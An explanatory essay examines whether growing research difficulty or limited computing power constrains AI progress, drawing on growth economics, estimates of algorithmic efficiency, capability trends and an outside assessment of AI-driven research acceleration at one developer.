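# Do harder-to-find ideas, rather than hardware, limit AI progress, and does growth stay bounded either way?

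## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems improve for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, through more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Researchers also find better ways to use that power, such as new model designs, improved training methods and cleaner data. Forecasts of how capable AI systems will become, and by when, depend on how long each kind of progress can continue at its present pace and what would slow it.

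Some forecasters think hardware is the main limit on AI progress. Others think the main limit is research itself, because the easy improvements came first and each later one takes more work than the last. On this view, the growing difficulty of research would hold back progress even if hardware stayed plentiful. A common reply to this second group is that research effort is finite too, so growth stays bounded either way.

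### The dispute step by step

No single author lays out the whole exchange. What follows is a reconstruction from several writers, with numbers so that each step can stand or fall on its own. The argument runs:

1. AI progress is slowing or will slow.
2. Computing power keeps growing, so hardware is not the cause.
3. Each algorithmic improvement takes more research effort than the last.
4. So rising difficulty governs the pace of AI progress.

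And the reply:

5. Research effort cannot grow without limit.
6. So growth is still bounded, and the limit has only moved.

Steps 1 to 4 are an argument by elimination. Something slows progress, hardware is ruled out, and the difficulty of finding ideas is the explanation that remains. The conclusion therefore depends on the case for ruling out hardware, which is weak because an input can grow and still be in short supply. Suppose a lab doubles its chips, but the experiments worth running now need four times as much computing power each. The lab can then run only half as many useful experiments, even though it has more hardware than ever.

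Past growth also doesn't guarantee future growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the computing power OpenAI uses for research and development grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025. It infers slower growth from about 2028, based on the company's own spending projections.

Step 1 is also open to question. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It concluded in November 2026 that the company had made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate covers only one company and is imprecise. METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto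 freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Still, if progress is not slowing, there is no slowdown for step 4 to explain.

The claim that improvements get harder to find (step 3) has the clearest published support. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, states it in almost the same words and gives examples of easy, one-time gains that AI researchers have already made, such as removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more cautious. It says that the general tendency of research to get harder probably applies to AI too, but that it is unclear whether this is already slowing AI research.

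### Levels, growth rates and the price of progress

This dispute is easy to misunderstand if you confuse a level with a growth rate. A level is the amount of something at a given moment, and a growth rate is the proportion by which that amount rises over a period. A savings account that starts at £1,000 and gains £100 every year grows by 10% in the first year. At the start of the eleventh year the balance is £2,000, so the same £100 adds only 5%. The growth rate has halved, even though the balance has risen every year and will keep rising.

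Most of the economics here concerns the rate of growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the study behind much of the modern debate, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth (growth at a constant percentage rate) is getting harder to achieve. They define one "idea" as whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so a research team that adds the same absolute amount every year has fewer ideas each year by their measure. Clancy, who reviews the evidence for the OECD in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable consensus about the data, but similarly notes that the failure of steady effort to bring steady progress depends on measuring progress in a particular way.

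**Algorithmic progress** is a fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, through better methods or better data. One convenient fixed level is the performance of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This means efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. They add that a fuller account would also look at what models can do with their training, beyond how well they predict text.

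Many writers call algorithmic progress "software progress", with some reason. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because much of the saving in compute may come from better data and comparatively little from new algorithms.

**Effective compute** is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A lab with four times last year's computing power and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used the idea to put hardware and algorithmic gains on a single graph, and forecasters have used it ever since as a common measure of both.

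This measure has flaws. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing power in small and huge training runs, but some improvements save a far larger proportion in huge ones. Another problem is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the computing power used to train the teacher. This counts as a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained, and it does not let a lab use the same budget to go beyond what the teacher can do.

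**Research effort** means the inputs to research in a given period. Bloom and colleagues measure it by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. A firm that spends $50 million when a researcher costs $250,000 is buying the effort of 200 researchers. If its budget and the wage both double, its research effort stays the same.

AI research complicates this, because researchers need large amounts of computing power to test their ideas, and authors disagree about what to count as research effort. Whitfill and colleagues count only the computing power used for experiments, and add human labour in an appendix. Tadepalli counts human researchers and the computing power that runs AI systems as researchers, but deliberately leaves out experiments. The choice matters for the reply in steps 5 and 6, because some of these authors treat chips as a large part of research effort, or even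 all of it, so "bounded by research effort instead of chips" does not contrast two separate things.

**Research productivity** ties the other terms together. It is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort that produced it, so that

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

If 100 researchers double a lab's algorithmic efficiency in one year, and some years later the lab needs 200 researchers to double it again in a year, research productivity has halved even though progress is as fast as before. Computer chips are the standard real example. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

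Step 3 is therefore the claim that research productivity falls as AI technology improves. Progress may still not slow, because the growth rate also depends on research effort, the other factor in the equation. If effort rises as quickly as productivity falls, the growth rate stays constant. Steps 1 and 3 need separate evidence.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

In the strict sense, a **bottleneck** is a scarce input that caps the pace of progress however much the other inputs grow. Suppose a lab's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month, and every improvement must be tested before it counts. Ten researchers cannot think up enough experiments to keep the chips busy, but a hundred can. With ten thousand, most would be waiting to use the chips. Once the chips are fully used, extra researchers add almost nothing, while extra chips raise the pace immediately.

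Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the idea as a maximum speed. If computing power stays fixed and the maximum is 100, AI software could improve at most 100 times faster than today, no matter how many AI researchers work on it or how clever they are.

People also use "bottleneck" in a different sense, to mean that each advance takes more of every input than the last, even though no particular input is in short supply. The next doubling of efficiency takes twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments as the last one did, even for a lab with plenty of both.

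If all inputs are held fixed, a lab limited only by a scarce input keeps progressing at the same capped rate. In a lab limited only by ideas getting harder to find, the growth rate starts to fall at once, because the same staff and chips are working on harder and harder problems. A one-off increase in all inputs raises the growth rate permanently in the first lab but only temporarily in the second.

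The literature often groups harder-to-find ideas with hardware limits. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay on what might follow once AI systems match human researchers, lists both limited computing power for experiments and "algorithmic progress becoming harder" as bottlenecks. For its Anthropic report, according to Infobae, METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and data. It saw no evidence of major ones for the next twelve months, though METR says it is not confident of that. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two more carefully, reserving "bottleneck" for inputs that cannot easily replace one another and treating diminishing returns to research as a separate obstacle.

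An imagined exchange in the Forethought note shows how the two arguments fit together. A sceptic says that AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power, so beyond some point adding AI researchers cannot speed up progress. The advocate accepts this but answers that the capped pace could still be very fast. The sceptic therefore needs the second argument, that each new idea takes more experiments to find, so even the capped pace will decline if computing power stays constant.

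The reply in steps 5 and 6 depends on the same distinction. Its claim that the limit "has only moved" treats research effort, rather than chips, as the scarce input. Step 3, however, describes a rise in the research effort needed to find each new idea. Whether the reply is right depends on whether this rise bounds growth as a scarce input does, and on whether "bounded" refers to the level AI technology can reach or the rate at which it gets there.

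### Why forecasters care

Assumptions about algorithmic progress can shift a forecast by many years. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, one of the best-known forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, originally gave a median of around 2050. The Epoch AI essay reports the criticism that this may have been more than a decade too late because the model's estimate of software progress was too low. Forecasters need to know what determines the speed of algorithmic progress as well as how fast it has been, because the hardware and difficulty explanations imply different forecasts once conditions change.

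If growth in computing power has been driving improvements in algorithms, a stall in the chip supply will slow those improvements too. Whitfill and colleagues study this case using METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In their model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projected spending, they project that AI systems able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that 80% reliability will be delayed by seven years.

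Those figures rest on the assumption that computing power is the only input to algorithmic research, which the three authors call contestable. Their equation also includes a term for ideas getting harder to find, so the two explanations are not mutually exclusive. In this model, that difficulty determines how much algorithmic progress a given growth in computing power produces.

If human work matters more than experiments, a chip stall does much less damage, because labs lose the hardware part of their growth in effective compute but keep most of the algorithmic part. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) comes closer to this view. Its analysis suggests that only very tight caps on computing power would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. That would be a problem for governments that hope to control dangerous AI by restricting chips, since better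 algorithms could eventually get around the restriction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises the question of whether algorithms would have improved more slowly without the build-out of datacentres. This can't be tested by rerunning history, but it is probably the question that best separates the two explanations.

Suppose the number of researchers multiplies while the supply of chips stays fixed. If the hardware explanation is right, most of the new researchers will have to wait to run experiments. If the difficulty explanation is right, they will speed up progress, but less than in proportion to their numbers, because people working at the same time partly repeat one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, for technology in general, 100 times the research effort in one year would speed up progress only about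 30 times, and calls this estimate conservative. The gain would also fade as the remaining ideas got harder to find, unless the number of researchers kept growing.

The two explanations differ most if AI systems take over the research. Labs then no longer have to recruit people to increase research effort, because every improvement in efficiency lets the same chips do more research. If scarce computing power for experiments limits progress, a fixed stock of chips still caps the pace. If rising difficulty is the main obstacle, the outcome depends on whether each improvement makes possible more extra research than the next one requires. If it does, the result is a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration with no new hardware. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that automation might boost research by far more than rising difficulty holds it back. A July 2026 report by the economist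 Phil Trammell, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, describes an obstacle that more chips would not obviously remove. Even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be capped by how well anyone can divide up their work and combine the results.

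## Whether AI progress is slowing

Step 1 is the claim that AI progress is slowing or will slow. This could refer to how fast models improve on tests, how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, or research productivity, which is how much progress each unit of research effort brings. Research productivity can fall for years while capability and efficiency grow as fast as ever.

Suppose a lab triples its algorithmic efficiency and quadruples its training compute every year, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. Its models gain 15 points a year on a capability index. Because ideas are getting harder to find, the lab has to double its research effort each year to maintain this pace.

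| Year | Research effort | Efficiency gain | Capability gain | Triplings of efficiency per 100 units of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3× | 15 points | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 3× | 15 points | 0.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 3× | 15 points | 0.25 |

By the third year, each unit of research effort brings a quarter of the efficiency gain it brought in the first. This decline isn't visible in the lab's models because the lab has been expanding its research. If it then stops expanding, efficiency will grow more slowly too.

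Capability growth can also slow even if research progresses as well as before. If the lab stopped adding training compute, its effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of twelvefold. Assuming that index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, the yearly gain would drop from 15 points to under 7.

### Capability since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so that Epoch AI can compare models over a longer period than any single test allows. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, puts growth at 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth in the best score therefore sped up in 2024 and has stayed at roughly the same pace since.

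Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such accelerations are real. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, to the history of four capability measures, and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

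Index points have no natural unit, however, so another scale could rank the models in the same order and still turn a straight line into a bend. It helps to have a measure in ordinary units, such as METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A March 2026 correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which would make the recent doubling time somewhat longer.

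Measurements of the time horizon are also uncertain. METR had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest, and it found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

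*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's view of publicly available models in November 2026. On the sceptical side, Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that its models can handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. But that length still grew, and four months is a short time in which to see a trend change.

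### METR's report on Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the speed of AI progress inside a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output figures and internal surveys. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it used Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.

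The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only statistical error within one method of analysis. When METR varied the analytical choices, Bot Mutiny reports, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. Even the lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean a slight acceleration.

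The answer depends heavily on unreleased models. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes those models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, with no other change in the rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well.

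The difference matters for forecasting because a jump may never happen again, while a steeper slope might continue. It also affects how much of the gain to credit to AI assistance. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic attributed the Mythos jump to human research but would not share the details.

#### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that the acceleration came from something other than faster growth in training compute. Training compute could still have kept growing at its old pace and contributed as much to progress as before.

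METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, but that fully autonomous work will probably matter more soon. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and one person's output can rise much faster than the company's overall progress.

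Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, proposes a different cause for the industry-wide acceleration. Popst estimates that the Epoch index began accelerating at least eighteen months before AI coding tools were much help to researchers, so AI assistance can't explain the start of it. Labs may instead have been scaling up expensive new training methods from a very low base, and a small budget is much easier to multiply by ten than a large one. If that explains most of the acceleration, the acceleration is temporary, and the "will slow" half of step 1 could still come true.

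#### The search for obstacles

Before the assessment, METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, for reasons close to those in the argument at issue here. It reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so a company could speed up only by greatly increasing some other input. During the assessment, METR saw neither strong diminishing returns nor any major obstacle for the coming year, even in the computing power used for experiments.

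This part of the report bears most directly on the dispute, but it is also one of the hardest to rely on. METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as more detailed data arrived. Outsiders also cannot retrace METR's reasoning because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic removed the analysis of obstacles from the public version.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of the conclusions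 but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

Anthropic's own earlier estimate was close. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both organisations used much the same internal data.

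#### The earlier rate

A speed-up of 1.9 can reflect fast recent progress or slow earlier progress. METR says it may have given too little weight to reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year but gained only 10 in a slow year. If it then gains 19 the next year, it is progressing 1.9 times as fast as in the slow year but less than 1.3 times as fast as normal. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together would fit both this explanation and METR's other one.

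METR also warns that its index favours tasks with easily checked answers, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere. Other errors could have the opposite effect, since some growth rates rose again very recently and the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice. The 1.9 figure is imprecise, but the errors would have to be large and nearly all in one direction for progress at Anthropic to be slowing.

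### Whether efficiency gains are shrinking

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more than estimates of capability. The Epoch AI essay on software progress collected published figures for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. These range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay's best guess, which also covers the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

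| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Published estimates for pretraining, from records of past models | 1.1× to 300× |
| Computing power needed to match GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | about 2.5× |
| A recent small OpenAI model compared with GPT-3, trained with the same computing power | 2× to 5× |
| Laboratory comparison of old and new model designs, extrapolated to large training runs | 2.23× |
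| Best guess for all stages of training (Epoch AI) | 10× (2× to 50×) |

The published estimates all start from a list of existing models, with each model's release date, training compute and test results. One way to use the list is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draw a line through them. This makes few assumptions, but the line may rest on only a handful of models, so a couple of odd ones can produce absurd results, such as one line that implied a 30,000-fold gain in efficiency per year.

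The alternative is to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on computing power and time. This uses all the data at once, but it relies on assumptions that may be false. A paper by the essay's author assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, one of the economists behind the compute-slowdown forecast, argued that this could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

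The data are also poor. Developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and tests rarely stay useful for long because models soon score close to full marks. Developers can also train models to do well on a particular test, and efficiency measured on that test then overstates efficiency in general.

The estimates differ partly because researchers are measuring different things. The GPT-2 figure covers only text prediction. Carefully chosen training data improves scores on tests of knowledge or reasoning much more, so those tests can show a faster rate for the same period. The laboratory comparison leaves out gains from better data and the later stages of training, while the tenfold guess is meant to include both. Estimates also depend on the size of the training run, because some improvements save a larger share of the computing power in bigger runs.

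According to the essay, the fast estimates are hard to reconcile with the visible changes in model design. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. If that figure is right, better data or the growing scale of training must explain much of the gain, because the two designs don't look different enough to account for it.

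None of these estimates is precise enough to show a slowdown. If the growth rate of efficiency halved, a tenfold yearly gain would become a gain of about 3.2-fold, and both numbers are within the essay's range of 2 to 50. Most of the methods also give only one average for a whole period. In the paper that treated all labs alike, the author assumed steady exponential growth from the start, so the result could not have shown a change of pace. To detect a slowdown, researchers would need to apply the same method to an earlier and a later period, with much better data for both. They would also have to count the later stages of training properly, because if effort moves to those stages, progress will seem to slow in any measure of pretraining alone.

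Some indirect evidence suggests that efficiency has not stalled. Capabilities improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and the essay suggests that better data is the most likely reason. At Anthropic, capability growth sped up, but training compute growth did not. If a model's capability depends on effective compute, efficiency must have started improving faster, unless the newer models did better only because they used more compute on each answer.

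### Disappointing training runs and shrinking test gains

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on the previous one less than the company had hoped. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Until then, most gains had come from pretraining ever larger models, so it was reasonable to wonder whether progress in general was about to slow.

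Over the next year, the gains came instead from using reinforcement learning to make models reason better. In this method, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens those that turn out right. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025 that the best score since the start of the year had risen from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. They added that these improvements came largely without bigger training runs.

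The 2024 reports may well have been right that returns from pretraining were declining, but it was a mistake to infer that the whole field was slowing. Returns from reinforcement learning could also decline, and another method may not be ready when they do.

El Louadi (2025) tries to show diminishing returns more directly in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critique of predictions that AI will soon improve itself explosively. One chart compares annual spending on AI research and development with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Spending rises to a projected $250 billion in 2025, from $52 billion at the start of the chart. The gain on MMLU was 16.1 points in 2021 and 3.6 points in 2025. El Louadi takes the rising cost per point as a sign of ordinary engineering with diminishing returns.

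No model can score more than 100% on MMLU, so the gains have to shrink as scores near the maximum, even if models are improving faster each year. If a model gets 40% of the questions right and its successors halve the number of errors every year, the scores go from 40% to 70%, 85% and 92.5%. The yearly gains shrink from 30 points to 15 and then 7.5, although the models are improving at a constant rate as measured by the share of errors eliminated.

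MMLU scores have risen close to the 100% maximum, from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 89% for GPT-4o in 2024. The 16.1-point gain in 2021 would eliminate about 29% of GPT-3's wrong answers, while a yearly gain of 3.6 points would eliminate about 32% of GPT-4o's. The two yearly gains look similar by that measure. With only about 11 points left after GPT-4o, no new model could have repeated the 2021 gain.

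El Louadi's second chart plots AI performance from 2012 to 2025, calculated from the growth in training compute and a fixed rule for how compute improves performance, not from test results. Performance improves smoothly, with no sign of acceleration. The calculation leaves out better algorithms, so the chart can't show whether progress in them sped up or slowed down.

The spending figures are harder to dismiss. Spending rose nearly fivefold, so if each year's models removed a similar share of the remaining errors, the share removed per dollar fell by a factor of a little over four. That is much smaller than the roughly twentyfold fall in points per dollar. It is also a rough measure of research productivity, because the last few questions on a test may be the hardest and some of the money may have gone on things other than research. If researchers' pay rose, spending also grew faster than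 research effort did.

### The sense of "slowing" that remains

Measured capability shows no slowdown, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency are too rough to reveal one. Harder-to-find ideas could still be limiting progress if research productivity is falling, as in the table at the start of this section, where the lab keeps up its pace only by doubling its effort every year. Progress would then be slower than it could otherwise have been, even if it were no slower than last year.

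The Anthropic findings don't settle whether this is happening, because the staff polls are too weak to show which of two cases holds. If progress has doubled while AI assistance has multiplied the company's research effort by four, research productivity has halved, but if effort has been multiplied by only 1.5, productivity has risen by a third. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as the example. That would mean productivity rose for a while, though he expects this effect to be small if most of the acceleration came from AI labour.

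A new method can raise research productivity for a year or two even in a field where ideas are getting harder to find over decades. Step 1 therefore supports the rest of the argument only if research productivity has fallen over a period long enough to include several such methods, from each one's early gains until those gains began to run out.

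## What it means for ideas to get harder to find

Step 3, the claim that each improvement takes more research effort than the last, comes from economists' debate about what keeps economies growing. Paul Romer's 1990 model implied that a constant number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a constant rate indefinitely, and that doubling their number would double the growth rate. In 1995 Charles Jones objected that research in the United States had expanded greatly while growth had stayed much the same. He proposed a model in which ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Economists have measured research productivity over long periods, though mostly in fields other than AI.

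### The law of motion

Jones's model comes down to one equation for how fast a technology improves:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of a method for training AI. dA/dt is the rate at which A improves, and R is research effort. The constant δ converts effort into improvement, and its value depends on the units of measurement.

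The duplication parameter λ measures how much extra effort adds when people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.75, they make only about 1.7 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

The last term, A^(1−β), represents the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Past discoveries can speed up research by giving researchers better tools and more knowledge, but they can also slow it down by using up the easiest improvements. The difficulty parameter β determines the net effect. Many economists write the exponent 1 − β as φ.

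Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one for the growth rate:

growth rate = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

With λ = 1, research productivity is δ · A^(−β), so a 1% improvement in technology lowers it by β%. The table shows what happens if research effort stays constant.

| β | Research productivity after A doubles | Time the next doubling takes | Yearly improvement in absolute terms |
|---|---|---|---|
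| 0 | unchanged | same as the last | grows in proportion to A |
| 0.2 | 87% of its old value | 1.15 times the last | grows, but more slowly than A |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times the last | stays the same |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 times the last | shrinks |

At β = 0, the equation gives Romer's result that constant research effort produces steady exponential growth. A small positive β slows growth gradually. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. With a β of 0.2, the tenth doubling takes about seven years, while with a β of 3, the third takes 128 years. If β were below zero, each improvement would make the next one easier, and growth would speed up even with the same number of researchers.

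For any β above zero, the growth rate stays steady only if effort keeps rising, and β determines how much effort has to rise.

### The chip industry

Some economists tried to defend the assumption that research productivity is constant. They argued that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the extra researchers spread out, and the number working on each product may not rise. Total research could then expand enormously without any line of research getting harder.

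Bloom and colleagues wrote their paper largely to test this idea, by following research on individual products. The *American Economic Review* published it in 2020.

In the 2017 version, the chip figures are based on research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. This spending rose 18-fold relative to the average income of male graduates between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, the trend known as Moore's Law.

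The estimate of β follows in three steps:

1. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is growth of about 7% a year. Chip density kept growing at the same rate throughout, so research productivity must have fallen by about 7% a year.
2. Doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year.
3. If λ is 1, β is the rate at which productivity fell divided by the rate at which the technology improved. 7 divided by 35 is 0.2.

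Both percentages are continuously compounded rates, so the second is 35% even though density rose 41% each year. Calculating without yearly rates gives the same answer. In 43 years density doubled about 21.5 times, a roughly three-million-fold improvement. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period, so on average each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

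Ideas for better chips therefore became only mildly harder to find per unit of progress. The headline number is large because the industry made so much progress.

The estimate of β depends somewhat on whose research counts. A narrow count, which includes only the share of each firm's research that its patents link to semiconductors, gives an 8-fold rise in effort and a β of about 0.14. A broader count gives a 26-fold rise and a β of about 0.22. Intel's research alone rose 347-fold, which would put β near 0.4, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so much of that rise reflects the company's early growth.

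The assumption about λ matters too. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 for their main results, partly because they measure effort in wages. If an expanding industry has to hire less talented people at lower wages, its measured effort rises by less than its headcount. Bloom and colleagues also expect duplication to be worse when a field doubles its research in one year than when it expands over decades.

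With λ at 0.75, the chip data imply a β of about 0.15. The ratio of λ to β is about 5 in both cases. Only this ratio can be estimated from a long period of steady growth, because heavy duplication with mild difficulty would produce the same data as no duplication with somewhat greater difficulty.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues made similar calculations for crops, medical research, individual firms and the US economy. The table gives some of their results. The crop figures use their broader measure of research, which covers work on protecting crops from pests and weeds as well as on better seeds.

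| What improved | Period | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 times higher | 18 times lower | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.3 times higher | 12 times lower | 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3 times higher | 5.8 times lower | 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2 times higher | 3.8 times lower | 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7 times higher | 1.7 times higher | −0.9 |
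| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 times higher | 5 times lower | none given |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 3.8 times higher | 9.2 times lower | 1.1 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 times higher | 41 times lower | 3.4 |

Cotton is the exception. On the narrower measure, which counts only research on better seeds, research productivity fell for cotton as well.

For diseases, the paper measures output by the years of life saved by falling death rates, and effort by the number of scientific publications. In 1985, each clinical trial publication on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, it corresponded to just over one year. But research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and the four economists accept that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. This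 is consistent with a new method having temporarily raised research productivity in AI.

The firm data are rougher, because a company's sales can grow for many reasons other than new ideas. But they cover far more of the economy, and research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample.

For the economy as a whole, research output is the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and capital do not explain. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

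β is more informative than the annual decline in research productivity, as a comparison of chips with the whole economy shows. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year for chips and 5% for the economy. But chip density grew 35% a year, while the economy's productivity grew about 1.5%. Each doubling of chip density took 14% more research effort than the one before. At a β of 3.4, each doubling of the economy's productivity would take about ten times as much research effort as the one before.

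Chip research productivity fell so fast because the industry was expanding its research so fast, and each advance left harder problems to solve. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the expansion was worthwhile because so many other industries needed better chips.

β also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count, so that a chip with a hundred times as many transistors is ten times as useful. The same history then gives a β of 0.4 for usefulness. A low β for transistors and a high one for bushels of corn may partly reflect what each unit is worth.

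### Percentage gains and absolute gains

The economist Brad DeLong doubts that constant exponential growth is the right standard. In the blog post *Must-Read*, DeLong (2017) estimated that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. He found it odd that anyone would be surprised that this took 25 times as many researchers, the figure in an early draft of the paper. Later that year, in *Should-Read*, DeLong (2017) asked again why a percentage measure should be the benchmark.

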